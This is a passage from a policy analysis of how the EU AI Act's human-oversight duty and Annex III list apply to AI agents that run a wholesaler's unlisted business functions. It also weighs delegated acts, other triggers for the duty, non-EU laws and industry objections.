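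| Ban on manipulation (Article 5) | Providers and deployers | Bars harmful deception of managers, staff or customers | Bars harmful deception of officials or the public | Bars harmful deception of those who set the budget |
| Transparency (Article 50) | Providers and some deployers | Notice to people who deal with the agent | Label on some published texts, unless a person reviews them | Notice to people who deal with the agent |
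| AI literacy (Article 4) | Providers and deployers | Support for staff who use the agent | The same for officials | The same for planners |
| GDPR Article 22 | Organisations that make automated decisions about people | Human intervention in some individual cases | Nothing for general rules | Human intervention in some individual cases, nothing for budgets |
| Platform Work Directive | Digital labour platforms | Oversight of decisions about workers | Nothing | Oversight of how the platform shares out work |
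| Algorithmic trading rules | Investment firms | Real-time oversight of trading | Nothing | Real-time oversight of trades, nothing for other spending |

One can argue that these duties together fill most of the gap. Makers of the strongest models have to test for dangerous behaviour before release, which benefits firms that use those models for unlisted work. People seriously affected by an automated decision can often have a human reconsider it. Trading, where mistakes spread fastest, has its own strict oversight. Much of the remaining work, such as buying desks, travel and packaging, mainly risks the firm's own money, which its owners have good reason to watch even without a law.

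This argument is fairly strong for a private company that makes a bad purchase. It is weaker for a ministry or a city, because the people harmed by a badly designed benefit rule or a cut in home care do not control the agent and cannot switch to another provider. The duties in the table give them very little protection when the AI drafts the rule or divides the budget.

The opposing argument is that none of the duties addresses the total share of decisions that an organisation has handed over. A duty can arise from a capable model, a conversation, a published text, a decision about one person or an order for shares. The wholesaler could meet every duty in the table whether it delegated 10% of its decisions or 90%. Only the open track in the Code might cover the combined effect across society, and it depends on companies that see a fraction of what their customers do.

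Both arguments can be right, since the first is about harm from particular decisions or from a misbehaving model and the second is about how many decisions people still make. Even good compliance work would not fully address the second. Nannini and colleagues conclude that an agent provider's basic task is to make a full inventory of the agent's actions, data flows, connected systems and the people it affects. Even if each of the wholesaler's 45 vendors drew up an excellent inventory, nobody would have to combine them.

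## How the list can be changed, and what could replace it

To bring the wholesaler's 45 unlisted functions under Article 14, the EU would have to add them to Annex III or change what triggers the duty. The Commission can add some uses on its own, by a delegated act under Article 7, but adding a ninth area to Annex III's current eight takes a new law from Parliament and the Council.

### Adding a use by delegated act

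Article 7 sets two conditions for adding systems to the list. The systems must be for use in one of the eight areas, and they must pose a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights at least as great as the risk from systems already on the list. The Omnibus left both conditions unchanged, according to Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act.

After the Commission notifies them of the delegated act, Parliament and the Council have three months to object, and either can extend this period by three months. An objection from either one stops the act. Either can also revoke the Commission's power at any time. Under Article 97, as amended by the Omnibus, the power lasts five years from 1 August 2024 and then renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council opposes the renewal.

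It is not quite clear when the Commission can first use this power. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 7*, the article applies to Annex III systems only from 2 December 2027, and that would leave 20 months of the first five-year term. Lawmakers exempted the Commission's classification guidelines from this delay but not its power to amend the list. The Commission may think it can use the power earlier, since it wrote in May 2026 that monitoring and revision apply even before the high-risk rules do. The difference is small in practice, because a new entry could not bind anyone before December 2027.

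To compare risks, the Commission must consider eleven criteria in Article 7(2). One is how autonomously the system acts and whether a person can override it. Autonomy counts when the Commission decides what to list, even though it makes no difference when a provider checks a system against the list. The Commission also considers how widely people use the system or are likely to, whether those it may harm can opt out of the result, and how easily the result can be reversed. Benefits to society and protection under other EU laws count against listing.

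In paragraph 451 of its draft guidelines, the European Commission presents these powers as a way to keep the list "future-proof". The Commission may also remove a use that no longer poses a significant risk, if doing so doesn't lower overall protection. It can change the conditions of the filter too, but this would not affect the wholesaler's agents, because they match no listed use.

### What the first review found

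Article 112 requires the Commission to assess every year whether the uses in Annex III need amending. The Commission must also review the areas in Annex III by 2 August 2028 and every four years after that, according to the European Commission's *Article 112* page.

The European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), dated 20 May, is the first annual assessment and proposes no change to Annex III. Many member states had told the Commission that they saw no need for one, mostly because the high-risk rules did not apply yet and nobody had experience with them. A consultation in the summer of 2025 drew 547 responses, and about a fifth of the respondents wanted to add uses, widen existing ones or add new areas. The Commission also sorted 3,791 incidents from an OECD database and looked more closely at the tenth or so that were likely to fall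 within an Annex III area.

In the Commission's view, a use can be added only if its risk is "demonstrable and comparable" to that of the listed uses. Novelty and public concern are not enough. The Commission gave no formula for this test and in practice compared how serious the consequences were. For instance, it decided against listing cameras that detect traffic offences, partly because administrative offences have less intrusive consequences than crimes. This is consistent with Gasiola and colleagues' view that severity comes first under the Act.

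It is hard to add a use to the list when there is little record of harm. One member state suggested listing systems that decide on driving licences, firearms licences and permits to work with explosives, but the Commission found "scant evidence" for this and will only monitor them. Seven weeks later, lawmakers wrote in the recitals to the Omnibus that biased tools for public permits and licences can restrict people's rights or keep certain groups from public services.

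The Commission is also monitoring tenant screening, debt collection, car and home insurance, AI companions, and systems that keep infrastructure reliable without being safety components. That last group could eventually include some of the grid planning that point 2 leaves out. The report does not mention AI agents.

This method would probably miss gradual delegation. The database relies mostly on incidents covered by the media, and a company that hands over its purchasing, pricing and planning over four years produces no such incident. National authorities may notice more, because the European Commission has encouraged them to look for systems that fall within one of the list's areas but match none of its listed uses. The next assessment is due in 2026.

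### An attempt to list agents that manage a company

Suppose the Commission tried to add "AI systems intended to manage a company's operations", including its purchasing, pricing and budget.

For most companies, the proposal fails because the agent's work falls outside the listed areas. The closest areas are employment, essential services and critical infrastructure, and a wholesaler's purchasing belongs to none of them. The Commission could argue that an agent running a company also manages its workers, so it is for use in the employment area. But this would extend the employment heading to purchasing, and under Article 112, extending a heading is a matter for the 2028 review. The Court of Justice can annul a delegated act that goes beyond the Commission's powers.

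Narrower entries would fit. Under employment, the Commission could list agents that plan closures and relocations, which would settle whether the parcel company's choice of regions is covered. Under critical infrastructure, it could list agents that plan a water company's investments.

The Commission could add policy drafting and much of public budgeting to the list by delegated act, because they fit existing headings, but it could not add the running of an ordinary company. Drafting laws fits the heading "administration of justice and democratic processes", which the Commission already interprets broadly enough to include political disinformation. Dividing a city's care budget fits the heading on access to essential public services.

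All of these entries would still have to meet the risk condition. The table shows how the main criteria apply to an agent that runs the wholesaler, leaving aside the problem of the area.

| Criterion | The wholesaler's agent | Does it favour listing? |
|---|---|---|
| Present or likely use | Rare today, but likely to spread | Partly |
| Personal data | Mostly prices, stock and contracts | No |
| Autonomy and human override | Works alone, and managers struggle to judge its plans | Yes |
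| Harm so far | Some business losses, little recorded harm to people | No |
| Possible extent of harm | Could affect staff, suppliers and a whole town, mostly indirectly | Partly |
| Dependence on the outcome | Customers can go elsewhere, staff less easily | Partly |
| Imbalance of power | Large for staff and small suppliers | Partly |
| Reversibility | Managers can cancel orders but need years to rebuild lost expertise | Partly |
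| Benefits | Lower costs and faster service | No |
| Protection under other EU laws | Good for individual staff, weak for everything else | Partly |

Dependence here means the dependence of the people who might be harmed, so it matters little that the wholesaler cannot manage without its agent. Article 7 also excludes claims for damages from the forms of redress it considers, so the revised Product Liability Directive does not count, although Nannini and colleagues include it among the laws that apply to agents alongside the AI Act.

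The combined harm from all the tools is the hardest to show. If the least risky use on the list scored 100 and each of the wholesaler's 45 tools scored 5, the tools would total 225, assuming such risks can be added at all, but no single tool would come near 100. The Commission can count everyone who uses one kind of tool, because the criteria include the extent of use and the number of people affected, but no criterion covers the combined effect of different tools within one firm.

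Listing company management as a single use would avoid this problem, since one agent that did all 45 jobs would score 225. Under paragraph 75 of the draft guidelines, linked tools that jointly served the new use would probably also count as one system. But the score has to measure harm to health, safety or fundamental rights. A board that can no longer judge its own plans has lost something important, though it is hard to say which fundamental right this loss harms. A ministry in the same position would be a stronger case, because the Act also protects democracy and the rule of law, as Gasiola and colleagues point out.

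The wholesaler would therefore need a ninth area. The Omnibus took about eight months from proposal to adoption, and the original Act took more than three years. If the Commission proposed a new area straight after the August 2028 review, the law might pass between spring 2029 and late 2031, followed by a transition period. The Commission does not have to wait for the review, since Article 112(10) requires it to propose amendments whenever they are necessary. A new law could also name loss of control as a separate harm, which a delegated act cannot do.

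### Other ways to trigger the duty

If lawmakers have to pass a new law anyway, they could stop tying the human oversight duty to a listed use. The table shows how other triggers would work.

| Trigger | Would catch | Would miss | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability of the model | Agents built on the strongest models, whatever their job | Routine work done by older models | Testing by a few large companies |
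| Autonomy or permissions | Agents that can spend money or sign contracts alone | Advice that people follow out of habit | A workable definition and a check of each set-up |
| Size of the deployer | Large companies and ministries | Small firms with few staff and many agents | Oversight of trivial tasks in large firms |
| Share of decisions delegated | The wholesaler at 90% | Firms just under the threshold | Regular measurement of every function |
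| Significant effects | Serious effects on people in any sector | Loss of control that injures nobody in particular | Case-by-case assessment and legal uncertainty |
| Use of any agent | All 45 of the wholesaler's tools, if they are agents | Other software | A small cost for each of very many agents |

The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit, assigns much of the responsibility to the companies that make the models. Its report *Ahead of the Curve* maps safeguards for agents to the Act's existing articles, so it is more a plan for applying the law than a case for a new trigger. In *Governing AI Agents Under the EU AI Act*, a talk about the report, the speaker said that everyone along the supply chain has responsibilities, but that model providers bear a particular share because they have the expertise and resources. That could make the wholesaler's agents more reliable, but it would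 not put a person in the purchasing department to oversee them.

Gardhouse and colleagues would look beyond the model and the system to the setting in which an agent works, including its tools and permissions. They set no threshold, but lawmakers could base one on their argument, for example by requiring human oversight once a firm lets an agent spend more than €10,000 a month without approval. The duty would then begin when the risk does and fall on the firm that gave the permission. A firm could avoid the duty by having an employee click "approve" on every order, so lawmakers would also need to test whether the employee had real influence over the decision, much as courts do for automated decisions under the GDPR.

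Hacker and Holweg argue in *A pragmatic approach to regulating AI agents* that oversight of multi-agent systems should move to the "orchestration layer", where agents interact across different systems. Nugteren, in a policy brief for the Canadian research institute Mila, supports this with an example from finance, in which trading algorithms wiped out nearly $1 trillion in market value within minutes although no single system malfunctioned. The EU's Code of Practice for model providers acknowledges such risks, but Gardhouse and Oueslati object in *The EU AI Act Is Not Ready for Agents* that it gives no guidance on how to reduce them or on whether model providers are responsible for them. A duty on whoever runs the orchestration layer would settle who is responsible, but it would cover the wholesaler's 45 tools only if they exchanged data.

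Of the triggers in the table, only the share of delegated decisions addresses total delegation directly. Kulveit and colleagues want to measure something similar across the economy, though they do not propose it as a legal threshold. To apply this trigger, a firm would have to list its functions, weight them and estimate how much of each it has delegated, and it could choose the weights to stay under the limit. The deployer's size is much easier to check, but if the limit were based on staff numbers, a wholesaler with 300 employees that replaced 270 of them with agents would escape the duty just when it had delegated the most. Turnover would be a better measure of size.

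A clause on significant effects would apply in any sector, as Article 22 of the GDPR does, so it would cover car insurance and tax remission, which Annex III leaves out. But each provider would have to judge the effects of its own system, which would encourage the risk hacking that Gasiola and colleagues describe.

A duty for every agent would avoid arguments about classification, except over what counts as an agent. It could be much lighter than Article 14 and require only a log, a way to stop the agent and a named person in charge. If that person spent ten minutes a day on each of the wholesaler's 45 tools, the work would take seven and a half hours, or about one full-time job. That seems manageable for a firm that has automated nine-tenths of its decisions, though it is unclear whether ten minutes would be enough to notice problems.

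Under Article 95 of the Act, the AI Office and member states already encourage voluntary codes of conduct through which providers apply the high-risk requirements to systems that are not high-risk. By August 2028, the Commission must evaluate how well these codes work. The codes cost little, but a provider that expects oversight to slow its agent down has no reason to sign one.

### Laws outside the EU

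South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, also relies on a list. The Act requires human supervision of "high-impact" AI, meaning systems that may significantly affect life, physical safety or fundamental rights in listed areas such as energy, health care, hiring and loan assessment. This list is easier to extend than the EU's because the government can add areas by presidential decree, whereas the EU needs a full law. A decree could in theory add company management, but only on the ground that it significantly affects life, safety or rights, and cumulative harm would be as hard to show as in the EU.

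Gardhouse and colleagues describe California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act and New York's RAISE Act as applying based on the company behind the technology rather than the technology itself. This is only partly true of California's act, whose strictest duties apply only to developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

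Such a law is easy to apply, because a company knows its own revenue and no one has to predict what customers will do with an agent. But Gardhouse and colleagues warn that it may miss capable agents from smaller companies. It also leaves out the deployer. California requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents, but these requirements do not oblige a wholesaler to supervise its purchasing.

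### Objections to extending the duty

Businesses object mainly to the burden. When lawmakers agreed on the Omnibus in May 2026, the industry groups CCIA and DIGITALEUROPE called it a missed opportunity for deeper simplification, while the consumer organisation BEUC said it weakened key protections, according to AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026* (2026). Lawmakers have moved some way towards the industry's position by writing in the recitals that compliance had proved more burdensome than expected and by softening the duty on AI literacy. That duty was one of the few that applied to everybody, so an oversight duty for every agent would reverse a choice lawmakers made only months ago.

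The criteria in Article 7(2) include the benefits of a system but not the cost of compliance. Gasiola and colleagues think that the Act as a whole nevertheless balances the reduction in risk against the burden on providers, deployers and regulators. Parliament or the Council could also veto the delegated act because of the cost, even if the Commission ignored it.

One reply is that a light duty might cost businesses less than paragraph 12 of the draft guidelines, which would apply all the high-risk requirements to agents marketed broadly without clear exclusions. Many vendors would probably rather give every customer a log and a stop button than meet all those requirements. Lawmakers could offer the light duty in exchange for a narrower paragraph 12, but vendors that can avoid the high-risk rules by adding one exclusion to their terms would have little reason to accept.

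Gardhouse and colleagues argue that oversight can undermine the main value of an agent, which is its ability to work alone. This objection is weaker against limits set in advance and a weekly review than against step-by-step approval.

The Partnership on AI, a coalition of companies, universities and civil society groups, wants policymakers to gather evidence on agents before they write prescriptive rules. This caution is reasonable, because the best-documented cases of agents running businesses are a few vending machines, a café and a shop. The Partnership recommends sandboxes, in which companies test new systems under a regulator's supervision. The Omnibus allows the AI Office to set up a sandbox for the systems it supervises, which include many leading agents.

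But a sandbox tests one provider's system, so it would not show how much a customer has delegated to 45 agents. Evidence from ordinary use is also unlikely to appear unless somebody is required to collect it. Article 7 calls for harm or serious concerns, shown for example by reports to national authorities, but the high-risk rules do not require providers of unlisted agents to report incidents. Without a duty to collect evidence, the wait for it could be indefinite.

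Regulators would also need people to use that evidence. Gardhouse and colleagues report that the AI Office had 125 staff in late 2025. They put its pay for senior technical roles at $52,000 to $109,000, compared with $126,000 to $175,000 at the UK's AI Security Institute. An office of that size could not inspect every agent in Europe. It could more easily read a one-page annual statement from each large company and ministry, listing the functions each has handed to AI and who could take them back.
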